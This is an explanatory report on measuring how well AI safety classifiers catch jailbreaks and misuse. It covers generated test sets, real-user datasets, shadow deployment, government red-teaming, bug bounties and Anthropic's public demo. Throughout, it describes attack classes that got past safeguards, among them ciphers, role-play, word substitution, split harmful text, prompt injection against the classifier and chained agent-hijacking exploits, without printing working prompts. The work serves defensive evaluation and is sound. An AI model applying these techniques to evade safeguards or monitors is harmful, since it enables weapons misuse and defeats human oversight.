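Such a generator would reverse the bias of a same-generator test, because a proposer rewarded for misses will drift towards the attacks the classifier catches worst. In the earlier example with five kinds of attack, suppose the proposer writes 10% each of the direct, template and translated attacks, 30% slow multi-turn attacks and 40% coded vocabulary. The classifier would score 59.4%, while its real detection rate is 80.2%. The score would therefore be useless as an estimate of that rate, but the missed attacks would be very useful for identifying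 the classifier's weaknesses.

This works only if the proposer can write coded vocabulary. The proposer starts from a fixed set of requests and explores outwards, and it gets no reward for a kind of attack it never tries. The filters can also reduce variety. Removing requests with similar meanings makes sense for finding new subjects, but it might also discard one of two disguises for the same forbidden question, because both have the same meaning.

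Generated attacks can also be varied without resembling human ones. A generator that writes the same trick in 40 languages may score well on variety and still never write a slow multi-turn attack. Li and colleagues found that models improved more after training on the proposer's requests than after training on human-annotated ones. That comparison measures how useful the data is for training, and a useful dataset can still miss many of the attacks people use.

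A developer could measure the generator's coverage directly by collecting human-written attacks and counting how many have a close match among the generated ones. If 120 of 200 human attacks had a match, coverage would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way if the attacks are independent. The developer could then read the other 80 to find out which kinds of attack the generator is missing.

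## Testing on human-written and real-user data

Real conversations contain requests that no generator wrote, so they can expose gaps that a generated test shares with the training data. Harmless conversations are easy to collect in large numbers, but real attacks are rare, and most public collections of them are small, old or partly machine-generated.

### False alarms depend on who is asking

Sharma and colleagues measured false alarms from their chemical-weapons system on four kinds of material, and the results differ by a factor of almost 70.

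| Material | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 random conversations | Claude.ai users | 0.38 points more refusals |
| 1,000 chemistry conversations | WildChat users | 3.4 points more refusals |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU | School and college exams | 1.50% flagged |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA | Graduate-level experts | 26.05% flagged |

The figures for conversations count only the refusals that the classifiers add. The assistant refused 3.6% of the chemistry conversations without the classifiers. The 0.38-point increase is 19 conversations out of 5,000, with a margin of error of about 0.17 points.

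A Claude model picked the chemistry conversations from WildChat, and the team kept only those the model was at least 99% sure were about chemistry. The team did not ask the model whether the conversations were harmless, so a few of the blocked ones may have been real attempts at misuse.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the GPQA figure to limited capability, since a small classifier may not understand advanced chemistry well enough to judge it. Larger classifiers did raise fewer false alarms on these questions. But the constitution may also have a coverage gap. Its harmless chemistry list covers subjects like cooking, cleaning products, batteries and school laboratory work, with little at research level. The harmful list covers purification and large-scale production. A classifier trained on both lists could learn to treat detailed technical chemistry as a warning sign in itself.

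A developer could tell the two explanations apart by adding expert-level harmless questions to the training data and retraining a classifier of the same size. If the GPQA rate fell sharply, the cause was a gap in the training data.

This problem barely shows up in an average over ordinary traffic. If one conversation in 1,000 is about graduate-level chemistry and the classifier blocks 26% of those, they add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall block rate. A sample of 5,000 conversations would include only about five on graduate-level chemistry. Exam questions are denser than most real questions, so 26% may overstate how often a working chemist would be blocked, but chemists would still notice the problem.

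The range of forbidden subjects also affects the false-positive rate. When the team applied the same improved method to the bug bounty's constitution, which covers more kinds of weapons, the rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%.

### Shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, a classifier scores live traffic but cannot block anything, and the developer counts how many answers it would have stopped. Because misuse is very rare, the developer can treat the flag rate as the false-positive rate without labelling any of the traffic.

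Cunningham and colleagues ran the month-long trial of their final system this way, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and published the 0.05% flag rate, or one query in 2,000, in January 2026. The first stage passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second, which uses more compute. The developer needs this figure to estimate costs.

The main advantage of live traffic over a fixed sample is its size. A million live queries would produce about 500 flags, enough to estimate the flag rate to within 0.004 percentage points. A sample of 5,000 queries would produce two or three flags.

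Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the older figure is a rise in refusals per conversation, while the newer one is a share of queries. The original system also had looser thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design and set it to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. It refused 0.073% of production queries, so the drop to 0.050% is about a third.

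A flag rate per query is also a poor guide to how often any one user is flagged. If false alarms were spread evenly, someone who sends 20 queries a day would get one about every 100 days. The GPQA result suggests that scientists get them much more often. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe, which is the first stage of the final system, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a fine-tuned classifier did. Breaking down the flags by subject would show whether a few groups of users get most of the false alarms.

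Developers learn nothing about missed attacks from shadow deployment, because these attacks look like any other unflagged query. Attackers also have no reason to change their methods, because the classifier never blocks them.

### WildChat as a substitute for live traffic

Researchers without access to live traffic often use WildChat. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the dataset by offering free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to share their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected 1,039,785 conversations in 68 languages.

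People could use the service without an account, and it attracted an unusual mix of requests. In a sample of English conversations, 62% asked for help with writing or similar tasks and only 7% were about coding. More than 10% of user messages triggered at least one of two automatic toxicity detectors. OpenAI's detector labeled 89% of the toxic messages it found as sexual. A company that sells a coding assistant to businesses would see very different traffic.

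Results on WildChat therefore only roughly predict results in production. Cunningham and colleagues set their first exchange classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the same rate as the older design. In production it refused only 0.038% of queries, and the two systems' refusal rates differed almost twofold.

Sharma and colleagues used WildChat to set their thresholds, then also took their 1,000 chemistry conversations from it. If some conversations served both purposes, the 3.4 points could be slightly too low. The Claude.ai sample doesn't have this problem.

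WildChat is also getting old. About three quarters of its conversations contain answers from GPT-3.5, so testing an output or exchange classifier on it mostly measures how the classifier handles answers from a 2022–2023 model. A newer release runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, uses only the part before September 2024 because the later data has huge spikes of activity that don't look like conversation.

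### Mining live traffic for attacks

OpenAI had to find rare harmful examples when it built an early moderation classifier for sexual, hateful and violent content, harassment and self-harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats.

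They used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the examples that people label next. In each round, the classifier scored 500,000 production texts, and the team sent about 2,000 to annotators. They chose some at random, some for their high scores, and some for scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. About 40% of the chosen texts contained something undesired, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the chosen texts and 0.03% of the random sample.

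Markov and colleagues then compared three training sets, testing each on production text. The first had about 90,000 public examples. The second added 69,000 synthetic examples that the team curated to fix known weaknesses, and the third added 60,000 labelled production examples to the second. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Category | Public data | Plus synthetic data | Plus production data |
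|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

In the full experiment, synthetic data improved performance in seven of the eight categories. Production data improved it in all eight, and by more than synthetic data did in seven of them. In a separate experiment, performance fell when the team added a much larger amount of unchecked synthetic text.

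The experiment dates from 2022, and the synthetic examples came partly from GPT-3, so a current generator would probably do better. The result still shows that a classifier can be far from ready for use when it has never trained on the kind of text it will classify. In human red-teaming, the team found that their classifier gave high hate scores to any text containing "#", apparently because many of the hateful training examples were tweets.

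The classifier in the last column was trained and tested on production text, which is reasonable because that is the text it has to handle. However, the method for selecting text to annotate can miss attacks that the classifier confidently scores as harmless. Those attacks reach the annotators only through the random part of the sample, where they are as rare as in production traffic.

If a developer builds a test set only from text that the classifier flags or is unsure about, the test can overstate the detection rate. Suppose traffic contains 1,000 attacks, of which the classifier flags 700, is unsure about 100 and confidently passes 200. The test would give a detection rate of 87.5% (700 of 800), although the true rate is 70%. Randomly sampling low-scoring text as well corrects this, but only if the sample is large enough to contain attacks.

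### Older test sets and current classifiers

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains 10,166 real prompts collected from a public demo of the open chatbot Vicuna over two weeks in spring 2023. About 7.1% were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreaks. OpenAI's moderation classifier caught 11.7% of the toxic prompts and 10.5% of the jailbreaks.

To save work, the researchers had people label only part of the collection. They treated 4,668 prompts as harmless because an older toxicity detector gave them low scores, a rule that missed one of 48 toxic prompts in a trial. They also used GPT-4 to look for mistakes in their harmless labels. The set contains about 178 jailbreaks, half of them in the test part, so a detection rate of 80% on the test jailbreaks has a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 points.

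Lin and colleagues trained a small language model on six older toxicity datasets combined, and it reached an F1 score of 42.7 out of 100 on half of ToxicChat. The same model reached 72.1 when they trained it on the other half. Both halves come from the same demo, two-week period and annotators, so a classifier can also gain an advantage from being trained and tested on the same source when the data is real.

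*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) took the opposite approach, using human labels on model-written prompts. Its test set has 1,725 pairs of prompts and answers from the same synthetic pipeline that produced much of its training data. Three people labelled each pair. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.55 on whether prompts were harmful and 0.50 on whether answers were. Human labels protect against a labelling error shared by the training and test data, but the test set still lacks any kind of attack that the pipeline does not produce.

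GPT-4 extracted the pipeline's jailbreak tactics from real conversations in WildChat and a similar collection, and the pipeline combined two to seven tactics in each attack. But the team used OpenAI's moderation classifier to choose those conversations. If the classifier missed as many jailbreaks there as it had on ToxicChat, many tactics were never extracted.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a report on a newer open classifier, lists the F1 scores of two Qwen3Guard models on these sets in strict mode, which counts controversial prompts as unsafe.

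| Test set | Source of the prompts | Qwen3Guard 4B | Qwen3Guard 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Users of a chatbot demo | 69.5 | 68.9 |
| OpenAI's public moderation set | Web text and model-written text | 68.3 | 68.8 |
| WildGuardTest | Language models | 85.6 | 88.9 |
| HarmBench | Researchers | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Qwen3Guard does far better on ToxicChat than OpenAI's classifier did in 2023, but scores slightly below the small model that Lin and colleagues trained on half of the dataset. The comparison is rough because they scored their model only on the prompts that people had labelled. Still, it suggests that a classifier's score on a test depends on its familiarity with the test's labelling rules and typical prompts, as well as its ability to recognise harm.

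F1 depends on how common harmful prompts are, so the 20-point gap between ToxicChat and WildGuardTest doesn't measure how much performance drops from machine-written to real prompts. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of harmless ones. On a set that is half harmful, its F1 is 92. With the same detection and false-positive rates on a set that is 7.1% harmful, like ToxicChat, its F1 is 70, because harmless prompts make up about 42% of the flagged prompts, up from 5%.

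Both models get every answer in HarmBench right, so the set can no longer show which is better. *HaloGuard 2.0* and *RealGuard* (2026), another paper that compares safety classifiers, both report scores of about 79 for the two models on harmful answers in WildGuardTest. Since the human annotators often disagreed about those answers, even an excellent classifier might not score much higher.

*ExpGuard* (2026) tests classifiers on harmful prompts about finance, medicine and law, subjects that the older sets mostly lack. OpenAI's moderation classifier gets an F1 of 0.5 out of 100. Markov and colleagues built it around sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, so bad financial advice would not count as harmful under their rules. The score reflects the subjects this policy leaves out and doesn't measure how well the classifier enforces the policy it has.

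Older datasets are also reused as training data. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a small classifier, describes training on WildGuard's training set and testing on five prompt benchmarks, including WildGuardTest. WildGuardTest comes from the same generator as the training set, even though a different team runs the test. WildGuard's training data also includes prompts from WildChat, so a developer who trains on it and measures false alarms on WildChat could be testing on conversations that were in the training data.

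Collections of real jailbreaks are less varied than their size suggests. Zhao and colleagues found 9,845 uses of the seven most common jailbreak prompts in WildChat, with success rates between 16% and 71%. Many users had copied prompts word for word from the internet. A classifier could catch nearly all of these attempts by memorising seven texts, without learning to detect new jailbreaks.

Attacks also change over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) presents ten months of dated prompts, both harmless and jailbreaks. A detector trained on one month of human labels and then retrained on its own labels did as well over the whole period as one trained on human labels throughout. This is encouraging for gradual change, when most new attacks are similar enough to older ones for the detector to recognise. But when a detector that labels its own training data misses an attack, it trains on that attack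 as harmless and will keep missing it.

### How many chats a detection rate needs

A developer with access to live traffic might prefer to skip the old collections and measure the detection rate on a random sample. If a share $\pi$ of chats are attacks and the classifier catches a share $r$ of them, the number of chats needed for a margin of $m$ either way is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, r(1-r)}{m^2\,\pi}.$$

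Suppose one chat in 100,000 is an attack and the classifier catches 80% of attacks.

| Chats in the random sample | Attacks expected | Margin on the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | No useful estimate |
| 1 million | 10 | 25 points |
| 6.1 million | 61 | 10 points |
| 24.6 million | 246 | 5 points |
| 615 million | 6,150 | 1 point |

For a margin of 5 points, at one minute per chat, reviewers would need about 410,000 hours, or 205 years of full-time work for one person.

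A developer could first have a language model label the chats, so that people check only those labelled as attacks. If the model wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless chats as attacks, people would have to check about 24,600 false attacks along with at most 246 real ones, which would take about 410 hours. But they would never see the attacks that the model missed. If the classifier misses the same attacks, the estimated detection rate will be too high.

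Checking only flagged chats doesn't solve the problem either, because it can't reveal missed attacks. The classifier catches 197 of 246 attacks and misses 49. Reviewers who read 100,000 random unflagged chats would most likely find no attacks. That result is consistent with up to about three missed attacks per 100,000 chats, or 738 in the full sample, so the developer would know only that the detection rate is between 21% and 100%.

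Comparing two detectors that make unrelated mistakes can give an estimate of the detection rate with less work. In WildChat, Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user messages and OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one detector had flagged and found that most were toxic. If we assume that all the flags were right and the misses were unrelated, OpenAI's classifier caught $3.73/8.12 = 46\%$ of toxic messages, and about 13% of all messages were toxic. If both detectors tend to miss the same messages, the true detection rate is lower than 46%.

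*JailbreaksOverTime* describes another way to find attacks that a classifier scored as harmless. The method separates a suspected jailbreak template from the harmful request inside it, then tests whether the template gets a model to give harmful answers. It can find these attacks because it checks their effect instead of their wording. It works poorly on slow multi-turn attacks, which have no fixed template to extract.

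## Red-teaming by outside experts

Live traffic contains too few attacks to show how often a classifier misses them, so developers also pay or invite people to attack their systems, a practice called red-teaming. Anthropic and OpenAI have had their safeguards tested by contracted specialists and by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Expert testers have found universal jailbreaks even in a system that had held up well against other attackers.

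### What testers get and what counts as success

Expert testers usually know far more about a system than ordinary users. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving government testers several versions of its models, from unprotected ones to ones with full safeguards, so the testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. Anthropic also gave them details of how the safeguards worked, known vulnerabilities, the policy on forbidden requests and the classifiers' scores.

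Seeing the classifier's scores saves testers a lot of time. If a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 blocks two versions of an attack, scoring one 0.95 and the other 0.60, the tester can tell that the second came closer to working and develop that one. Without the scores, the tester would know only that both were blocked.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for its safeguards against biological misuse. From May 2025, UK AISI had access to prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also turned off account bans for the testers. UK AISI repeatedly attacked the safeguards and OpenAI strengthened them, with meetings about once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August.

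CyberScoop reported that the government researchers could also see training data, but neither company lists it as something it shared. If the testers saw the classifiers' training data, they could have looked directly for kinds of attack that it lacked.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a two-step test for whether a contracted red-teamer's attack succeeds. The attack must first get the model to give forbidden answers on several examples, which OpenAI judges with rubrics. OpenAI then tries the attack on longer tests such as CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, because a jailbreak that works on single questions may fail on a long hacking task.

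| Test | Testers | Special access | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | CAISI and UK AISI | Unprotected models, safeguard details, classifier scores | Several universal jailbreaks, one of which led to a redesign |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, May to August 2025 | UK AISI | Helpful-only models, policy guidance, the monitor's reasoning | More than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports |
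| GPT-5.6, from June 2026 | Four private organisations | The monitor's reasoning, live classifier labels | Unspecified findings, all of which OpenAI says it mitigated before launch |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | UK AISI | The monitor's reasoning, exact policy wording, live classifier labels | Universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round |

Most of the public information about these tests comes from the companies being tested. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and a statement from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, both refer readers to the companies' posts about the 2025 work. The companies have reason to emphasise weaknesses they have fixed. They also don't say how many hours the government testers spent, which makes it hard to compare the tests.

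### What people find that a generated test misses

A human tester can read each reply and adjust the next attempt, while a generated test sends a fixed list of prompts. Government testers found universal jailbreaks, including one that encoded harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's usual detection missed them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that jailbreak, because other attacks could have exploited the same weakness.

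Testers also got past the classifiers by splitting harmful text into pieces inside a longer prompt. The older design had done well on Anthropic's automated test but had much the same weakness, and Cunningham and colleagues built their exchange classifier partly to fix it.

Some attacks targeted the classifier itself. The testers found a form of prompt injection in which certain false statements in a conversation could make an early version miss harmful content. Anthropic says it has fixed this weakness. A generator instructed only to disguise questions for an assistant won't write such attacks.

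Other attacks avoid the classifier altogether. UK AISI found configuration errors in OpenAI's products that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs can also act as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the whole system end to end. When a developer feeds test prompts straight to a classifier, every prompt reaches it. If the classifier catches 98% of those prompts, but 5% of real attacks take a route it doesn't monitor, the real detection rate is 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 93%, and an attacker who knows about that route gets through every time.

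People also combine weaknesses that look harmless separately. In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The team found two software vulnerabilities and at first thought nobody could exploit them because of other protections. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled the agent's computer session and impersonated the user on other websites. Safety classifiers are meant to stop misuse, not attacks on users like this one, but combined attacks can defeat misuse safeguards too.

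### What testers share with the generator

Testers choose their own methods, but the developer often chooses what they try to extract. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests for UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. UK AISI found a jailbreak that worked on every request, but the test could not show how the safeguards handle harmful subjects that OpenAI left out.

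The developer's written policy has a similar effect. Testers who read it can target forbidden content more efficiently, but if the policy omits a kind of dangerous information, their briefing probably does too. The omission would then affect both the generator's training data and the human test. Cunningham and colleagues also graded human attacks with rubrics that language models wrote, much as in Anthropic's automated test.

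OpenAI says its private testers have learned its categories of harm by working with it over many launches, so they don't have to learn them again each time. But testers who know a company's categories well may look for weaknesses mainly within them. They also read the same published research on jailbreaks that developers use when writing instructions for a generator.

Many testers now use language models. CAISI, for example, used ChatGPT Agent to help find vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. If a tester's assistant comes from the same model family as the generator, both may omit some of the same kinds of attack.

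Developers can reduce this overlap by asking outsiders to help choose the targets. OpenAI wrote four scenarios about new biological threats with feedback from independent experts, and shared them with selected outside groups. That work led to six new tasks for testing the safeguards. The safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that red-teamers wrote while attempting these tasks. OpenAI calls this an early result and is still adding scenarios.

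### Universal jailbreaks that the bounty missed

Cunningham and colleagues offered a bounty to people who could break their two-stage system, in which a small classifier passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one. Participants looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found one that got answers to all eight with detail similar to an unguarded model's. But according to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using substantial effort and automated tools.

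The paper does not identify these experts or say how long they worked. Its acknowledgements thank UK AISI, CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for red-teaming various versions of the system. The paper also does not say how detailed the answers were, so we cannot tell whether the experts' jailbreaks met the standard that the bounty participants missed.

That standard was high enough to exclude five attacks from the bounty that each answered more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Those five arguably fit the paper's general definition of a universal jailbreak, which requires success on only a majority of questions. Attackers may therefore have got most of what they wanted even when a paper reports "no universal jailbreak".

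The bounty result was accurate for the people who took part, but experts had more skill, better tools or more information. The way people divide their time matters too. Suppose an attack takes $k$ discoveries, each building on the last, and each takes a random time with an average of $m$ hours. If the times follow an exponential distribution, a person who works for $t$ hours finds the attack with probability

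$$1 - e^{-t/m}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{(t/m)^j}{j!}.$$

The table compares a hypothetical bounty, in which 100 people each work alone for 20 hours, with one expert team that works for 200 hours. The attack takes 150 hours on average in every row.

| Discoveries needed | Chance that the bounty finds it | Chance that the team finds it |
|---|---|---|
| One, taking 150 hours | Almost 100% | 74% |
| Three, taking 50 hours each | 55% | 76% |
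| Six, taking 25 hours each | 2% | 81% |

The bounty uses ten times as many hours. It almost always finds attacks that need one good idea, but it usually misses attacks that need six in a row. Total hours are therefore a poor measure of protection against a patient attacker.

Cunningham and colleagues' final system also did well in bounty testing, where no jailbreak answered all eight questions at even half the detail. The footnote concerns only the two-stage system, and the paper doesn't say whether experts outside the bounty attacked the final one. The earlier calculation assumed that a classifier with a serious gap would sometimes pass a human campaign, and the two-stage system is nearly a real example of this.

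### Automated and human attackers on the same model

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 allow a rough comparison between automated search and human experts. The company used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one barely affected the model's abilities, since with blocking turned off the model solved 83.0% of CyberGym tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI added protections.

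UK AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's abilities, and some worked on long hacking tasks. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and mitigate each one before launch, but UK AISI expects more testing to find similar jailbreaks. This account comes from OpenAI, as UK AISI's list of publications includes no post on these tests.

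The comparison isn't controlled, because UK AISI had information that real attackers lack, and OpenAI doesn't say whether its automated search had the same information or attacked the same version. The drop to 0% is for one attack, measured after OpenAI had fixed the weakness that attack exposed, so it shows that the fix worked but not how the system would handle a new attack.

An earlier test had a similar result. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work and could not verify OpenAI's final fix.

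OpenAI tested GPT-5.6's monitoring system on a difficult set that combined real traffic, conversations from its investigators, and synthetic examples. The system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. Mixing sources makes this a better test than one from a single generator, but these averages can still hide a jailbreak that works reliably.

Automated attacks can be very effective when experts design them. Government testers built a system that improved a weak jailbreak of Anthropic's safeguards step by step until it became an effective universal one. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced boundary point jailbreaking, an automated technique that it says generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Unlike a fixed test set, an attack that improves step by step can exploit weaknesses its designers didn't know about.

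Developers have started to include some of this in their own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of attack prompts, half of them from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to write training data. In another test, attackers adapt over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of $n$ attempts. Passing this test is much harder than achieving a low average failure rate. If each attempt succeeded independently 1% of the time, the model would withstand 100 attempts with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

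Both tests measure the assistant without its production classifiers, so they don't directly show how well the classifiers work. The fixed prompts were also meant to beat earlier GPT models, which partly explains why those models did worse. The same could be true of OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, in which it reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

### From test results to a safety argument

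Developers don't usually claim in their safety arguments that nobody can break their safeguards. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model, and aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. Without one, an attacker would have to get past the safeguards repeatedly, since a cyberattack might take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. Repeated attempts could also lead OpenAI to restrict or ban the account. An internal report with this reasoning informed the company's decision to release GPT-5.6.

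UK AISI's testers found jailbreaks within hours, which is evidence against the claim about effort. But they had the monitor's reasoning and the classifier's labels. The strength of that evidence depends on how much time this information saved, and OpenAI gives no estimate. A developer could measure the time saved by giving two equally skilled teams the same task and only one of them the extra information.

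A finished jailbreak works without the classifier's labels, so anyone who obtained it could use it. But UK AISI judged that OpenAI's biological safeguards had improved a lot by the end of the 2025 tests. By then, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, which would probably get a real attacker banned. Bans protect less against someone who spreads the work over many accounts.

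OpenAI also says it trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that their mistakes are less likely to coincide. This only partly addresses the problem of dependent evidence, because both still follow the company's view of what is harmful.

Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections to models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons. For these models, one of its Risk Reports covers real-time classifiers, monitoring after the fact, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response. It also covers the threat from publicly known, highly effective universal jailbreaks, with evidence of how available they are and whether Anthropic has fixed them. An argument that combines these protections can still hold after someone discovers a jailbreak, provided that the company learns about it and responds quickly.

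Developers also reuse safeguards from one model to the next. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same ASL-3 protections as Claude Opus 4.8 because it judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical and biological risk than another model, Mythos 5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. If so, earlier red-teaming would be partly relevant to a new model. But a more capable assistant may follow a disguised request that an older one would garble, so attacks that failed on the old model are worth retrying on the new one.

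## Bug bounties and public contests

Few organisations have expert teams like UK AISI's, and those teams have limited time for each system. In a bug bounty, a company pays people for the flaws they report, and a public contest lets almost anyone attack the system. Both bring in hundreds or thousands of attackers whose ideas did not come from the company's generator. Anthropic has published the most detailed results, from three programmes that tested successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers.

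### A bounty against a prototype

Sharma and colleagues ran the first programme through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. They invited 405 people, mostly from 800 applicants whose written answers Claude 3 Opus had scored for effort, skill and ethics. Most of those invited had attacked language models before. An estimated 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and ran into a block at least three times.

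Participants had to find one strategy that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half as much detail as a helpful-only model's. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it covered. For most of the programme, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once. They also received a description of the system's design, so they had more help than a real attacker would.

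The team estimated the effort from usage logs. They divided time into fixed-length blocks, counted a block as work if a participant sent at least one query in it, and chose the block length that best matched the hours 69 participants had reported in a survey. The estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. It may be too high, since people tend to overstate their hours.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. The team set aside 28 as invalid, off-topic or superseded, and nine of the remaining 85 contained answers to more than six questions. When the team required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report covered more than five questions, and the best participant covered six across all their reports. One report that had seemed universal relied on a software error that sent users up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had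 flagged an answer. The programme paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour.

This result depends heavily on the choice of questions. A universal jailbreak has to get past even the hardest question. Only four reports got past it, while more than 30 got past the easiest. If the team had replaced the few hardest questions with easier ones, the same attacks might have counted as universal.

The bounty result also depends on thresholds that no company could use. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result is weak evidence of how a usable system would have done against the same participants. Sharma and colleagues later built a version that raised far fewer false alarms, but the participants never got to adapt their attacks to it.

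Participants tried many kinds of attack, including long conversations that escalated gradually, role-play, encodings, text hidden in images, and harmful tasks broken into harmless-looking pieces. No successful report used a well-known universal jailbreak that states the harmful request openly. The training data included known jailbreak styles, so we would expect this if the classifiers had learned them well and attackers had switched to other methods. The highest-scoring reports mostly reworded the questions to sound harmless or prompted very long answers, which partly exploited the grader instead of the classifiers.

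### The public demo

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose classifiers covered chemical weapons. Participants had to get past eight levels, each with one question, and an automated grader showed them whether each answer was detailed enough. Anthropic did not change the classifiers during that time.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another was borderline, because that participant had to supply parts of the last answer and modify the attack for some other questions. The remaining two used methods that did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic's 2026 summary of its classifier work mentions one universal jailbreak from "a bug bounty program", which must mean this demo, since the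 earlier bounty found none.

In total, 13,960 people tried the demo, with more than 800,000 chats over an estimated 10,000 hours or more. Anthropic attributes about 3,700 of those hours and more than 300,000 of the chats to the 339 participants who passed at least one question. The demo therefore produced one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours or one per 10,000 hours, depending on which group we count. The smaller group is a better guide to what skilled attackers can do, but Anthropic chose its members because they had succeeded.

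The timing of the prizes makes the five days hard to interpret. The demo began without a reward, and on its third day Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total. The successes may have come late because the problem took that long to solve, because the money drew in better attackers, or both.

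Participants had an advantage over real attackers because the grader confirmed each correct answer immediately. A real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also notes that in normal use it could watch for people who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, and could update the classifiers when it found a weakness.

### Why known kinds of attack still worked

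Anthropic lists four classes of attack among the most successful in the demo. If the generator had never written examples of one of these classes, that would be a coverage gap. The table compares the list with what Sharma and colleagues say about their chemical-weapons classifiers. The demo also covered chemical weapons, but Anthropic does not confirm that it used exactly those classifiers.

| Successful class of attack | What the published training method includes | Likely problem |
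|---|---|---|
| Ciphers and encodings | Training to block any attempt to set up coded communication | Output classifier reads the answer alone |
| Role-play, often through system prompts | Varied system prompts in augmentation; role-play named in the input classifier's instructions | Too few or too narrow examples |
| Harmless words in place of harmful ones | Obvious substitutions named in the input classifier's instructions | Too narrow examples, or output classifier reads the answer alone |
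| Prompt injection | No mention | Possibly a missing kind |

At least three of the four classes were therefore familiar to the team. Prompt injection is the most likely to have been missing from the training data, but the generator may have written examples of it. Participants in the earlier bounty had already tried it, and Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their training data for security reasons.

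A developer with the training data could find out why the classifier misses a kind of attack by comparing its detection rates on the generator's examples of that kind and on people's. If the generator has written no examples, that kind is missing from the training data. If the classifier catches 97% of the generator's role-play attacks but only 60% of people's, the generator covers role-play too narrowly, and more varied examples should help. If it catches 60% of both, more examples of the same sort will probably not help, because the classifier lacks either the ability or the information to recognise the attack.

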